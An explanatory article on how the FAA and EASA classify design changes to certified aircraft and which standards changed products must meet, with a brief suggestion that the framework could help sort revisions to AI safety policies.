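# FAA major and minor design changes and the changed product rule, and their use for sorting AI safety policy revisions

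## What a type certificate fixes, and the four classes of change to it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, approves the design of a new model of aircraft, engine or propeller by issuing a type certificate. The certificate covers every product the company later builds to that design, possibly over several decades. Designs change a good deal in that time, as manufacturers lengthen cabins or fit more powerful engines and other companies install their own equipment. When the FAA (2000) last rewrote its rules on such changes, it pointed to a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to old ones. Each change raises the question of how much of the original approval still holds.

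US law in effect sorts changes to a certified design into four classes, from changes a manufacturer can make with little FAA involvement to changes so extensive that it needs a new certificate. The rules are in Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). Two of its sections, 21.101 and 21.19, determine which version of the safety standards a changed aircraft must meet, and people in the industry call them the changed product rule. In April 2024 the FAA chartered the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee to consider amending that rule. The committee's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026) appeared in July 2026, and the existing text was still in force that August.

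### What the certificate contains

A type certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet and the regulations with which the FAA has recorded compliance. This definition is in section 21.41 of *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.

The type design is the technical definition of the product. It consists of the drawings and specifications; the information on dimensions, materials and processes that defines structural strength; and the airworthiness limitations, such as the intervals at which operators must inspect or replace certain parts. It also includes any other data an engineer would need to judge later products of the same type by comparison.

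To obtain a certificate, the applicant submits the type design with test reports and computations. The FAA must then find that the product meets the airworthiness standards, or that other factors provide an equivalent level of safety where it falls short. For an aircraft, it must also find that no feature makes the design unsafe for its category. Flight tests for reliability alone take at least 300 hours if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine not previously used in a certificated aircraft, and at least 150 hours for most other aircraft.

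An applicant must generally meet the standards in effect on the date it applies. The list of these standards, each at a stated version, is the certification basis. It also records exemptions and special conditions, which are extra requirements the FAA writes for a novel or unusual feature that the general rules do not adequately cover. An application stays valid for five years for a transport category aircraft (the category that includes airliners) and three years for any other product, unless the FAA agrees to a longer period at the outset. A company that misses this deadline must reapply or meet the standards of a later date.

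The version of a rule is its amendment level. The standards for transport category airplanes make up Part 25, and the FAA numbers its amendments to that part in sequence. Before Amendment 25-64, issued in 1988, a seat had to meet only a static standard of 9g, meaning it had to hold under a steady load of nine times its weight (FAA, 2005). The amendment upgraded the static standard and added a dynamic one of 16g, where the load comes suddenly, as in a crash. To do this, the FAA revised section 25.561 on static loads and added section 25.562 on dynamic testing. An airliner's certification basis would ordinarily include the older seat standard if its maker applied in 1987, and the newer one if its maker applied in 1989.

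### Why standards rise and makers prefer the old ones

A type certificate stays in effect until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or otherwise ends it. A new amendment to Part 25 does not by itself change the certification basis of older designs. After 1988, a manufacturer could therefore keep building an older model with seats that met the older standard, while its newer models had to meet the newer one. The FAA proposed a separate rule to close this gap in 1988 but did not issue the final version until 2005. According to the US Department of Transportation's summary, the rule applied to newly built aircraft in airline passenger service whose types were certificated after January 1, 1958.

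Standards rise mostly because investigators and researchers learn more about how accidents happen and how people survive them. The department justified the 2005 rule this way, citing research, accident data and analysis on protecting occupants.

Manufacturers have reason to keep the older standard, because the tests and calculations from the first approval remain usable under it, while a new version may require new ones. Under the 16g rule, seat makers complained most about the head-injury criterion, a value computed from the impact, the acceleration of the head and the duration of the event. FlightGlobal reported that they had to test each seat position together with the structures around it, and that they considered the standard extremely hard to meet, perhaps impossible in some positions. Seat makers had an interest in saying so, but the extra testing did cost money, and a design with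 a long safe record may protect passengers about as well as one that meets the latest standard. The FAA accepts that argument in some cases.

Whether a change requires a new type certificate matters more as the original certificate ages. The FAA observed in a 1997 proposal that an applicant who needed a new certificate for an extensive change could face standards considerably different from those for the original product.

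### Two routes for a change

Section 21.113 of the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates* covers major changes that do not require a new type certificate. The holder of the product's type certificate may apply either to amend it or for a supplemental type certificate (STC). Anyone else must apply for an STC. An STC consists of the type certificate already issued for the product and the FAA's approval of the change, so it always depends on an existing design, either the applicant's own or someone else's.

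The FAA's outreach slides, *Application of § 21.101 Designation of Applicable Regulations*, give a typical example. A manufacturer builds a helicopter approved only for flight under visual rules. One company then obtains an STC to install four electronic display screens, a second adds navigation and communication radios, and a third adds an autopilot. None of these changes removes the visual-flight restriction. Modifiers also work on large airliners. The company Greenpoint planned to fit a Boeing 787-8 with single side-facing seats that had airbags in the shoulder belts. The FAA wrote special conditions for these seats, and the conditions became part of the certification basis.

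Companies choose to make most changes, but section 21.99 covers changes the FAA requires. If the FAA has issued an airworthiness directive (its order to correct an unsafe condition) and finds that the design must change, the certificate holder must, on the FAA's request, submit a suitable change for approval.

### The ladder of four classes

FAA rules first divide design changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics relevant to airworthiness, and every other change is major.

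A major change is significant if the product does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold. Examples in the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), the agency's main guidance on the subject, include giving an unpressurised aircraft a pressurised fuselage and converting a land-based airplane to operate from water. A major change is substantial if it is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly all of the product's compliance again, because most of the old evidence no longer applies.

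The consequences below follow that guidance and the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*.

| Class | What the maker must do for approval | Which standards the change must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Use a method acceptable to the FAA; approval can come before the FAA receives any data | The existing certification basis |
| Major, not significant | Give the FAA the data, show compliance and certify it in a statement | The existing certification basis, if it is adequate for the change |
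| Significant | Same as for other major changes | The latest standards for the change and the areas it affects, unless an exception applies |
| Substantial | Apply for a new type certificate | The standards in effect on the date of the new application, for the whole product |

The two right-hand columns cover separate questions. One is who must approve the change and on what evidence, and the other is which version of the standards the approver should use. A major change does not by itself make current standards apply. A manufacturer can submit full data, and FAA engineers can review all of it against rules that are several decades old.

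The FAA's *How to Establish the Certification Basis for Changed Aeronautical Products* (2017), an order to its own staff and to delegated organisations, treats every minor change as automatically not significant because, in the FAA's view, only major changes have "sufficient extent of change to warrant review" under section 21.101. A company that wrongly calls a change minor therefore avoids both the closer approval procedure and the question of whether newer standards should apply.

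For a change in the second class, the old rules apply only if they are adequate. They may not be if the manufacturer brings in a material or feature they did not foresee, and the FAA gives new powder metals and composite materials as examples. When the old rules are inadequate, the FAA selects a later version of the relevant rule or, if none exists, writes a special condition, even though the change is not significant.

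When a change is significant, the latest standards apply only to the change itself and the affected areas, meaning any part or characteristic that the change alters physically or functionally. A longer fuselage, for instance, affects handling and emergency evacuation as well as structure. In a sample certification basis from the FAA, an aircraft is certified to section 25.1309(a), on equipment and systems, as of Amendment 25-41, and the version current on the date of application is Amendment 25-123. The applicant proposes the later version for changed and affected areas and keeps the earlier one everywhere else, so two versions of the same rule would apply to different parts of the aircraft.

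An applicant may never use a version of a standard older than the one in the existing certification basis. For transport category airplanes, the applicant must also meet the applicable provisions of Part 26, a set of continued-airworthiness and safety-improvement rules, even where section 21.101 would otherwise allow older standards. Light aircraft, mainly those of 6,000 pounds or less, come under a more lenient version of the rule. Changes that may increase noise, emissions or fuel consumption have their own additional labels and standards.

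### Who decides the class

The applicant proposes a class and a certification basis, and the FAA determines whether they are right. If the applicant accepts the latest standards for the change and everything it affects, nobody has to decide whether the change is significant. Otherwise, the latest amendments are the starting point, and the applicant must justify using an older version for any area affected by a significant change.

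Under the FAA order, a project manager in an aircraft certification office made a preliminary finding on whether a change was significant and notified the directorate responsible for the relevant standards. The directorate normally made the final finding. If the change was significant and the applicant wanted exceptions, the FAA used a document called a G-1 issue paper to record the certification basis and its view on whether each exception was valid.

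For some projects, no FAA office makes the finding. The agency can authorise an organisation, which may be the manufacturer, to do certification work on its behalf under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Some ODA projects do not require a letter notifying the FAA of the programme. Under the order, these counted in advance as not significant, provided the organisation had proper authority and managed them according to its procedures manual. The previous version had delegated the "not significant" decision to applicants, and the FAA replaced that passage with references to its ODA and project-notification procedures. The classification still depends heavily on how well those procedures separate routine projects from the rest, because the people who apply them may work for the company that wants the change.

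Anyone judging a revised AI safety policy must similarly decide how much of the old policy survives and who ought to approve the new one. Such a policy is a developer's published commitments on when a model is too dangerous to train or release without stated safeguards. The aircraft classes may be of interest as a worked example because they have written tests and a long record of argument over how to apply them.

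## Minor or major: the FAA's 2009 attempt to define the line

One sentence in section 21.93(a) of the eCFR separates minor changes from major ones. A change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on five named characteristics, from weight to operational characteristics, or on a catch-all category of "other characteristics affecting the airworthiness of the product". In 2009 the FAA tried to turn this sentence into a step-by-step procedure. Trade associations for parts makers, suppliers and repair stations objected, and by April 2010 the agency had decided to start again.

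### The wording of the test

Engineers can calculate a change in weight or balance quite precisely, which settles part of the test. Reliability and operational characteristics leave more room for argument. The final phrase leaves the most, because it covers anything else that affects airworthiness, such as how quickly passengers can leave the cabin. A company therefore can't classify a change as minor just by showing that it affects none of the five named characteristics.

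The definition has no word such as "adverse", so a change that improves the design can still be major. A stronger wing spar (the main beam inside the wing) has an appreciable effect on structural strength, so fitting one is a major change even though it improves the wing. Improvements count because a stiffer spar, for example, may pass more load to the parts around it, and nobody knows whether those parts can take it until someone checks.

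Major is also the default, so a change that doesn't clearly fit the definition of minor gets the stricter classification. US regulators have switched the default for alterations to aircraft, which have a separate but similar set of definitions. In 1942 they defined minor alterations in detail and made the rest major, but by 1952 they instead defined major alterations and made the rest minor. This history is in the FAA's *Clarification of Major/Minor Repairs or Alteration Working Group Task 1* (1994), the file of an advisory group the agency set up in 1994, which reported in June 2001.

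The group spent much of its effort on the word "appreciable". One dictionary defined it as "possible to estimate, measure, or perceive". On that reading, any measurable effect would make a repair or alteration major and the word would add almost nothing, so the group concluded that the drafters must have meant more. It distinguished between no effect, some effect and an appreciable effect, and only the last would make the work major. Canada's regulators had avoided the word by writing "other than a negligible effect", but the group found that a thesaurus listed "inappreciable" as a synonym for "negligible".

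It recommended replacing "appreciably" with "significantly" in the definitions for repairs and alterations. The same substitution in section 21.93 would cause confusion, because "significant" already has a different meaning in section 21.101.

The group did not expect better wording to remove the need for judgement. Earlier regulators had tried exact lists. Under the 1940 rules, a repair to two adjacent wing ribs was minor and a repair to three was major. A European working group had considered sorting repairs by component, which would have made every repair to a rear pressure bulkhead major, but rejected the idea as inflexible. People were already complaining about the boundary in 1941, when a government safety official wrote that "no regulation affecting civil aeronautics has caused so many inconveniences, delays and confusions". Sixty years later, the FAA still believed that industry classified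 too few repairs and alterations as major, while companies complained that inspectors classified too many that way.

### What depends on the answer

The FAA's *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information* (2023) notes that some certificate holders can approve their own minor changes under section 21.95. These changes must still comply with the airworthiness requirements, but an FAA engineer may not see the evidence before approval.

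Under section 21.97, an applicant for approval of a major change must submit data, show compliance, tell the FAA how it did so, and provide a certifying statement. The descriptive data become part of the type design. Approval of a major engine change covers only the specific configuration on which the change was made, unless the applicant lists other configurations and shows that the change is compatible with each.

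The classification matters even more to a company that does not hold the type certificate, because that company needs an STC to make a major change. This especially affects makers of replacement parts, who often sell under a Parts Manufacturer Approval (PMA), the FAA's permission to make and sell a part for someone else's certificated product. If the FAA decides that such a part is a major change to the design, the maker needs an STC as well as a PMA.

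### The procedure in the draft

AIN's *FAA Seeks Analysis of Major/Minor STC Changes* (2009) reported in early September that the FAA had issued a draft advisory circular, *Determining the Classification of a Change to Type Design*, to help STC applicants decide whether a modification was major or minor. An advisory circular describes an acceptable way to comply with a rule but is not itself binding. Under the draft, a company could use a different method if the FAA accepted it, but a company that chose the FAA's method had to follow it in all important respects.

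The method had two parts, a change analysis and a severity assessment. In the change analysis, the applicant described what the affected system did, how it connected with other systems, and how it was installed, both before and after the change. The applicant then listed every difference, however subtle, and considered whether any of them could create a hazard, alone or together. The FAA gave the example of a wire with a new amperage and a new route. Each difference might be harmless by itself, but together they could create a hazard if the new route passed close to the fuel system.

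In the severity assessment, the applicant traced each hazard through a chain of causes to an "undesired event" as close as possible to the level of the whole aircraft, then placed that event on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the failure would do | Class of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have little or no effect on safe flight | Minor |
| 2 | Possibly leave the aircraft or crew less able to cope with bad conditions or further failures | Minor |
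| 3 | Certainly leave them less able to cope, although the aircraft could still land safely | Minor or major, perhaps after consulting the FAA |
| 4 | Possibly prevent safe flight and landing | Major |
| 5 | Certainly prevent continued safe operation | Major |

A single event at level 4 or 5 was enough to decide the classification, and the applicant could stop there. The level depended heavily on which system the change affected. If a company fitted a new type of wire in the fuel system, the chain of events might end with a fuel tank igniting or rupturing, so the FAA presumed high severity. It presumed low severity for the same wire in the cabin entertainment system, unless the wires ran near something critical.

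A company using the procedure to show compliance would also send the FAA documents that gave the assessors' names and qualifications, described the design before and after the change, and listed each hazard with its severity.

The FAA defended the approach by citing Section 21.93(a), which concerns characteristics that affect airworthiness. In the agency's view, a change's final effect on airworthiness therefore determined whether it was major or minor. The draft then equated that effect with the severity level.

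### What the associations objected to

Three trade associations published criticisms. The Modification and Replacement Parts Association (MARPA) represents makers of replacement parts, the Aviation Suppliers Association represents parts distributors, and the Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA) represents maintenance companies. The lawyer Jason Dickstein wrote for the first two, so their criticisms were not independent. Members of all three would have paid for the extra analysis.

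Their strongest argument was that the severity scale measured the consequences of a part's failure instead of the effect of the change. ARSA (2009) gave the example of a fuel-system wire replaced with a thicker one that had the same insulation. A failure in the fuel system could destroy the aircraft, so the change would apparently be major however little the thicker wire affected airworthiness. The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Comments on the Draft Advisory Circular* (2009) extended the argument to a replacement part physically identical to the original. If the original's failure could bring down the aircraft, so could the copy's. A trivial difference, such as a new part name, could then start an analysis that ended at level 5.

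The FAA could have answered that its change analysis was meant to catch this. The applicant was supposed to look for hazards that came from the differences between the old design and the new one, and a new part name creates no hazard. That answer works fairly well for the identical part, but not for the thicker wire, which is a real physical difference. The scale did not account for how slightly the wire altered the risk or how unlikely the accident was, so the result would be close to the sorting by component that the European group had rejected.

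Industry groups also disputed whether companies had to classify their changes at all. MARPA's *New Proposed Standards for Distinguishing Major / Minor Changes in Type Design* argued that section 21.93 defined two classes but did not require anyone to show which one a change belonged to. Under the draft, a company might have to produce a formal analysis for a small, simple part that was obviously minor. The Aviation Suppliers Association added that the agency could not impose new record-keeping without approval from the White House budget office. It cited two enforcement cases, decided in 1987 and 2002, in which the FAA had failed to prove that a change or alteration was major. On this view, a company that never checked its classification but happened to be right had broken no rule, though the association conceded that some people might call this being "compliant by luck".

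This argument is weaker in practice than in theory, because a company has to choose one of the two approval routes and so must form some view of whether its change is major or minor. The draft would have added the written reasoning and, for a company that used the procedure, the burden of convincing the FAA.

The Aviation Suppliers Association also objected to the definition of an appreciable effect in the draft's appendix, where the FAA called an effect appreciable when a change would "invalidate previous compliance to certain applicable airworthiness standards". The association considered this circular, because major changes are the ones that need an STC. The definition seems better than the association allowed, since an engineer can check whether an old test report still applies to the changed part without first knowing whether the change is major. But the FAA made little use of the definition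 in its own procedure, where the result depended on the severity scale.

### The withdrawal and the guidance in 2026

On April 1, 2010, the FAA told commenters by email that it would rewrite the circular and publish a new draft in the third quarter of that year. AviationPros' *FAA Withdraws Major Design Change Guidance for Overhaul* reproduced the email with MARPA's reaction. MARPA had complained that the draft seemed to create more uncertainty than it removed, and that it would require STCs for some replacement parts that the regulations clearly did not class as major changes. AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* reported the same two complaints. MARPA had also sent the FAA a rewrite, which defined an appreciable effect as a significant one, as opposed to some effect or none. Adopting that definition would have repeated the working group's 2001 answer without specifying how large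 an effect had to be.

The FAA returned to the subject in 2023 with something much narrower. Congress had passed a certification reform law in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Fierce Electronics' *FAA toughens aircraft certification years after deadly Boeing Max crashes* connected the resulting policy to the aircraft's automated flight control system, some details of which Boeing had not disclosed to the agency. The law requires makers of transport category airplanes to give the FAA "safety critical information", which has five categories:

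- the design and failure modes of systems that can act on the controls or the flight path without a pilot's command;
- the same kind of detail for autopilots and autothrottles;
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome;
- poor handling qualities that meet the rules only with the help of software;
- safety assessments of the systems concerned.

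The FAA reasoned in its *Draft Policy Statement Regarding Classification of Type Design Changes* (2023) that all five categories relate to airworthiness characteristics, so a change that would materially alter information in these categories would have an appreciable effect and could not be minor. Aviation Week's *FAA Makes Progress On Required Certification Changes* reported that the FAA finalised the policy late that year.

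The draft policy gave FAA staff and delegated organisations six months to update their procedures, including those for projects that companies can run without notifying the FAA first. It applied only to type certificate holders amending their own transport category designs. It also included, in a milder context, the sentence that the parts makers had resisted in 2009: a certificate holder proposing a change "must determine the proper classification".

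A related FAA notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, signed in March 2026, gives some idea of what "materially alter" means. It extends interim guidance on how applicants should submit safety critical information while the agency works on a permanent rule. In that guidance, a change materially alters the information if it could affect or negate a showing of compliance, an assumption used in certification, or the FAA's level of involvement in the project.

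Severity therefore came back into the test, but in a more defensible form. The seriousness of a possible failure helps to determine which information is safety critical, and the company must then separately judge whether its change could affect that information. A thicker fuel-system wire on an airliner would be major if it cast doubt on the analysis showing that the tank was safe, but not simply because fuel tanks can explode. "Could affect" is still a broad phrase, and a cautious FAA engineer might apply it to many changes.

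For other changes, companies in 2026 still have to start from the wording of section 21.93(a). The 2023 policy relied on the regulations and the new law, and cited no general circular on minor and major changes.

### The European criteria

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from nearly the same definition but gives much more help in applying it. The EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, a compilation of the European rules on design changes with the agency's guidance, contains seven conditions. Any one of them ordinarily makes a change major:

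- The change requires an adjustment to the certification basis, such as a special condition, beyond a voluntary move to newer standards.
- The applicant relies on a new interpretation of the standards that EASA has not published or agreed to.
- The applicant shows compliance by a method not previously accepted for that kind of change.
- The change needs a considerable amount of new evidence, or a considerable reassessment of the old evidence.
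- It alters the airworthiness limitations or the operating limitations.
- An airworthiness directive makes the change mandatory, or the change is what brings a directive to an end.
- It introduces or affects functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

The last condition resembles levels 4 and 5 in the FAA's draft, and a repair station could make much the same complaint about it. Most of the others concern the evidence behind the approval, so an engineer can call a change major because the old tests no longer cover it, even if no particular failure looks dangerous. This is close to the definition the FAA had left in its appendix.

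When the conditions give an unreasonable result, an applicant can also ask EASA to reclassify the change, and the agency can take responsibility for doing so. A simple fix required by an airworthiness directive may be reclassified as minor, because EASA is already involved. The American associations questioned whether classification is necessary, but EASA's rule requires it for every change, and its guidance recommends recording the reasons.

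The definition ignores whether a change's effect is good or bad, but the European guidance does so less consistently. Under the guidance, a change that corrects an unsafe condition can be major. But some of EASA's examples cover only changes that "adversely affect" a characteristic, such as resistance to fatigue. This distinction matters more in the guidance on the master minimum equipment list, which sets out what equipment may be out of order when an aircraft departs. Requiring more working units before departure or allowing less time for repairs is a minor change, but extending the kinds of operation an aircraft may perform with equipment out of order is major.

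Documents have their own criteria, which are useful for applying the test to policy text. Spelling corrections, renumbering, translations of an approved flight manual, and clarifications that don't change the intent of operational documents are minor. A new interpretation of a certification standard is not minor, since an applicant could use it to reduce what it has to prove.

EASA supplements the conditions with examples of major changes for each engineering discipline, and the UK CAA publishes its own version as *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline*. Cutting a cargo door into a fuselage and lengthening the fuselage with extra sections are both major structural changes. The list has grown as new risks have appeared. The US Aerospace Industries Association reported that EASA had added changes that could allow unauthorised electronic access to an aircraft (AIA,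 2022). A company now has to consider that risk even if the original certification basis had no cybersecurity requirement. A long list of examples probably settles more everyday disputes than another definition of "appreciable" would.

### Three everyday changes

Suppose an airline replaces a worn part with one that another company makes under licence from the original manufacturer. The drawings and materials are the same, so none of the listed characteristics changes appreciably. This is a minor change, and MARPA used it as its example of an obviously minor one.

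Suppose next that the airline moves its seats closer together to fit in several more rows. The extra weight may matter, but evacuation is the bigger problem because more people have to leave through narrower gaps. In Europe, a new layout is major if it requires a reassessment of emergency evacuation, and EASA lists seat-row spacing as a factor to consider. The change is also major under the American definition, because of its catch-all phrase. The FAA's 2009 scale would have fitted this case poorly, because it mainly measured whether an aircraft could still fly and land, and slow evacuation prevents neither. A very small change in spacing could still be minor if it left the evacuation evidence valid.

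The thicker fuel-system wire is the borderline case. If it adds very little weight, fits the existing clamps and connectors, and leaves the safety analysis unchanged, there is a good argument under section 21.93(a) that it is minor. The 2009 draft would probably have made it major because of its location. The European answer depends on whether the wire "affects" a function whose failure would be catastrophic, and a sensible applicant would ask the agency. The answer changes if the new wire is stiff enough to rub against a neighbouring part, or if the company also raises the current it carries. The applicant has to do some analysis to find out, which is perhaps the best argument for what the FAA attempted in 2009.

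### Noise, emissions and fuel efficiency

Three further labels cover environmental effects. They do not replace the classes, so the same change can be minor and "acoustical", for example. Section 21.93 of the eCFR defines them as follows:

- An acoustical change is a voluntary design change that may increase an aircraft's noise. The label covers large transport airplanes, jets, most smaller propeller airplanes, helicopters and tiltrotors.
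- An emissions change is a voluntary change to an airplane or engine that may increase fuel venting or exhaust emissions.
- A fuel efficiency change is a voluntary change that may increase either an airplane's maximum takeoff mass or its fuel efficiency metric value, a measure of fuel burned in cruise that takes account of the airplane's size. The label came with the fuel efficiency standards that the FAA adopted in February 2024.

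All three categories depend on the direction of the change, so fitting a quieter engine is not an acoustical change, although it may well be a major one. The threshold is also lower than for airworthiness, because a possible increase is enough and nobody has to decide whether it is appreciable. Raising an airplane's maximum takeoff mass is a fuel efficiency change whether or not the airplane burns more fuel for its size.

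The FAA offsets this low threshold with specific exclusions. On a jet, flying with the landing gear down or carrying a spare engine outside the fuselage is not an acoustical change. A temporary change of engine or nacelle (the engine's housing) is also excluded if the approved design limits its use to 90 days. Helicopter operators can add or remove external equipment, floats or skis, or fly with the doors off, without making an acoustical change. No change to a helicopter used exclusively for agricultural work, firefighting or carrying external loads counts as acoustical.

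Europe's basic definition has no separate labels of this kind. It includes environmental characteristics in the main test, so an appreciable increase in noise is enough to make a change major.

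## The 2000 rule that made current standards the default

After a company classes a change as major, it must determine which version of the standards the change has to meet. Before 2000, it could usually choose the old version. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) made the latest version the default and required applicants to justify using an older one. The agency used the same title for its 1997 proposal and for the notices that later delayed and corrected the rule.

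### What applicants could choose before 2000

Until the early 1940s, a company that changed an approved product, for instance by offering a different engine, had to apply for a new type certificate and meet current standards. The burden was small because the standards changed slowly. When technology and standards began to change faster, the FAA's predecessor relaxed the requirement so that only quite extensive changes needed a new certificate.

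For other changes, the old section 21.101 let applicants choose between the regulations in the existing type certificate and those in force on the date they applied. An applicant who chose a newer regulation also had to meet any directly related amendments, so they couldn't use a rule the FAA had relaxed while ignoring a related one it had tightened. The FAA had no authority to require newer regulations just to make the product safer.

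The agency had more power when a change involved a novel feature that the old regulations did not cover adequately. It could then require newer regulations or write special conditions, but only to achieve the level of safety the old regulations set. For example, a new kind of cockpit display in an airplane with a 1965 certification basis had to be only as safe as the 1965 rules required.

Since 1990, an FAA order had favoured starting from the latest standards, but it did not have the force of a regulation. Companies that modified aircraft under STCs said the agency had never tried to apply the order to them.

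### Why the FAA changed the rule

The trend towards derivatives worried the FAA mainly because small changes add up. Some airplanes then in production had evolved from models certificated 25 years earlier. Each version might differ little from the last, but the newest could differ considerably from the original without having to meet all the recent standards. The FAA said these airplanes had features that addressed the intent of most current standards, though the old rule did not require their makers to demonstrate this. It did not claim that the airplanes were unsafe.

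Regulators and companies in several countries were also concerned that some derivatives had an unfair competitive advantage over new designs, which had become enormously expensive and had to meet later standards. In 1989 the FAA joined Canadian and European regulators, manufacturers, airlines and a pilots' association on a task force sponsored by the Aerospace Industries Association. The task force later became a working group of an official advisory body, the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (1994), which sent the FAA a draft rule in October 1994. The FAA proposed a nearly identical text in May 1997.

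The FAA did not want to apply every new standard to every part of a changed aircraft. Redesigning parts that the change did not affect could be unreasonably costly, or make the aircraft less safe if the new parts had unforeseen problems. The agency also saw little sense in changing a well-understood design with a good service record to meet a new standard, unless the standard was written to correct a deficiency in that design or the service record was irrelevant to the standard.

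### The reversed default

Paragraph (a) of section 21.101, in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, now requires an applicant to show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the airworthiness standards in force on the date of application. Paragraph (b) allows an earlier version of a standard if the applicant shows that the change is not significant, that it does not affect a particular area, or that complying with the newer standard would be impractical or would not materially improve safety.

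The rule mainly shifted the burden of justification from the FAA to the applicant. Previously, the old standards applied unless the FAA found that they were inadequate or that a newer amendment was directly related. The new rule requires the latest standards unless the applicant justifies using older ones. The FAA expected this to reduce its administrative work somewhat.

One commenter doubted that the FAA would keep enough power, and gave the example of a company replacing the separate round-dial instruments in an old transport airplane with an electronic display. The FAA had added rules for such displays, and the commenter feared that the exceptions would let the company avoid them. The agency replied that the change would be significant and that the company would find it difficult, if not impossible, to qualify for an exception.

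The FAA also simplified section 21.19, on substantial changes. The old version listed changes that automatically required a new type certificate, such as a different number of engines. Over 25 years the agency had granted many exemptions from this list, so it kept only the general test of whether a change required investigating nearly all compliance again. Companies could not expect much more leniency. When one applicant wanted to replace a transport airplane's turboprops with turbofans, the FAA said such a change would normally still be extensive enough to require a new certificate.

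### Objections to the rule

The FAA received over 90 comments on its proposal. More than half concerned light aircraft and STCs. Among the others, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) argued the rule was too weak. It wanted a changed product to be, as far as practicable, as safe as a new one introduced at the same time. Under the proposal, an area unaffected by any change could stay on superseded standards indefinitely. The CAA also thought the wording meant the FAA would assess one change at a time, and wanted it to measure changes from the original design.

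The FAA partly addressed the second objection. The final rule requires the agency to consider each change "in context with all previous relevant design changes", but the analysis starts from the latest certification basis, not the original one. *Advisory Material for the Establishment of the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2001), the FAA's first guidance on the rule, explained that a company that reaches a significant change through a series of smaller steps should end up with about the same level of safety as one that makes the whole change at once.

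The FAA did not answer the objection about unaffected areas well. Another commenter proposed that the agency review these areas every ten years while the aircraft stayed in production, and that manufacturers build any resulting improvements into new aircraft within three years. The agency saw no need, because it left these areas alone on the grounds that the change did not affect them. That is consistent in a rule about changes, but it means that a part can keep its old standard for decades if nobody alters it or anything that affects it. The FAA had also considered complete recertification every ten years and decided it was not practicable.

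AECMA, the European manufacturers' association, suggested that whenever the FAA wrote a new standard, it should state whether the standard applied to changed designs, newly built aircraft or aircraft already in service. Companies would then not have to negotiate each case in private, possibly with unequal results. The FAA replied that it already considered retroactive application for every new standard, but that a general decision could not take account of the costs and benefits of a specific change. AECMA's proposal would have been more predictable, but it would have forced the agency to guess how a standard would suit modifications that nobody had yet designed.

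Fairchild, an aircraft manufacturer, suspected that the real problem was unfair trade advantage, not safety. The FAA acknowledged that competition had helped start the work but said it had justified the rule on safety grounds. Another commenter predicted that higher certification costs would stop companies from improving existing designs. The FAA disagreed but offered no data.

### What the FAA expected it to cost

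To estimate the new rule's costs, the FAA drew a random sample of 250 projects from 13,448 recent applications for amended or supplemental type certificates. A team of experienced certification staff then judged how the rule would have affected the 227 projects they had enough information to assess.

| Likely result under the new rule | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| No later standards, because the change is not significant | 49.3% |
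| No later standards, because they would be impractical or add nothing material to safety | 9.7% |
| Later standards, adding less than 10% to costs | 36.1% |
| Later standards, adding 10% to 25% | 3.5% |
| Later standards, adding more than 25% | 1.3% |

About 41% of projects would therefore have had to meet some later standard, usually at modest extra cost. The agency projected 20-year costs of $53.1 million for administration ($24.6 million in 1998 present value) and $128 million for compliance ($59.4 million in 1998 present value).

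The FAA had no reliable data on project size, so it based the compliance figure on an assumed average project cost of $100,000, about the cost of an emergency medical system for a helicopter. The estimate may be reasonable for small modifications, but it gives little idea of what the rule would cost the maker of a new airliner derivative.

The FAA expected 48% of small firms' applications to need later standards, compared with 29% for large firms, and estimated small firms' average compliance cost at $3,198 per project. The FAA's notice of May 2001 recorded one commenter's claim that the true cost would exceed $15,000 per STC application, but the agency left its estimate unchanged because the commenter had supplied no data. Both figures could be right, since the FAA's average included projects with no added compliance cost.

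The FAA did not quantify the rule's benefits. The Air Transport Association, which represented airlines, argued that the government should not adopt rules without such an estimate. It pointed out that the FAA had previously justified new Part 25 standards for new designs but had failed to show that they were worth the cost for derivatives. The FAA replied that the rule could not cost more than it was worth, because applicants did not have to meet a later standard if the cost was out of proportion to the safety benefit.

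This answer assumes that applicants will make the argument whenever it is justified. But according to the FAA's own analysis, an applicant would accept a later standard if arguing against it seemed likely to cost more than complying, so a small company might well pay for a test that did little for safety.

### The compliance dates

The rule took effect on June 7, 2000, but the FAA gave companies time to prepare. Compliance was to become mandatory on December 10, 2001 for transport category airplanes and on December 9, 2002 for most other products.

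In November 2001, less than a month before the first deadline, the FAA postponed both dates to June 10, 2003. Manufacturers had questioned whether regulators in different countries, or even different FAA offices, would apply the word "significant" the same way. The agency wanted more time to write guidance, train staff, and agree on common procedures with other authorities. AECMA's concern about unequal treatment was evidently reasonable.

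### Gentler treatment for light aircraft

Many companies that modified light aircraft complained that representatives of airliner manufacturers and their regulators had drafted the rule, and that the companies themselves had learned late in the comment period that it covered STCs. Justifying the older standards would be expensive for the small businesses that applied for most STCs. The Experimental Aircraft Association warned that few companies would attempt safety improvements on older designs.

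The FAA had little sympathy with the complaint about process. Several light-aviation associations had attended the October 1994 meeting at which the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee unanimously approved the draft. One was the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, whose letterhead the committee used when it sent the draft to the agency. But the FAA accepted part of the complaint about costs, which led to paragraph (c) of section 21.101.

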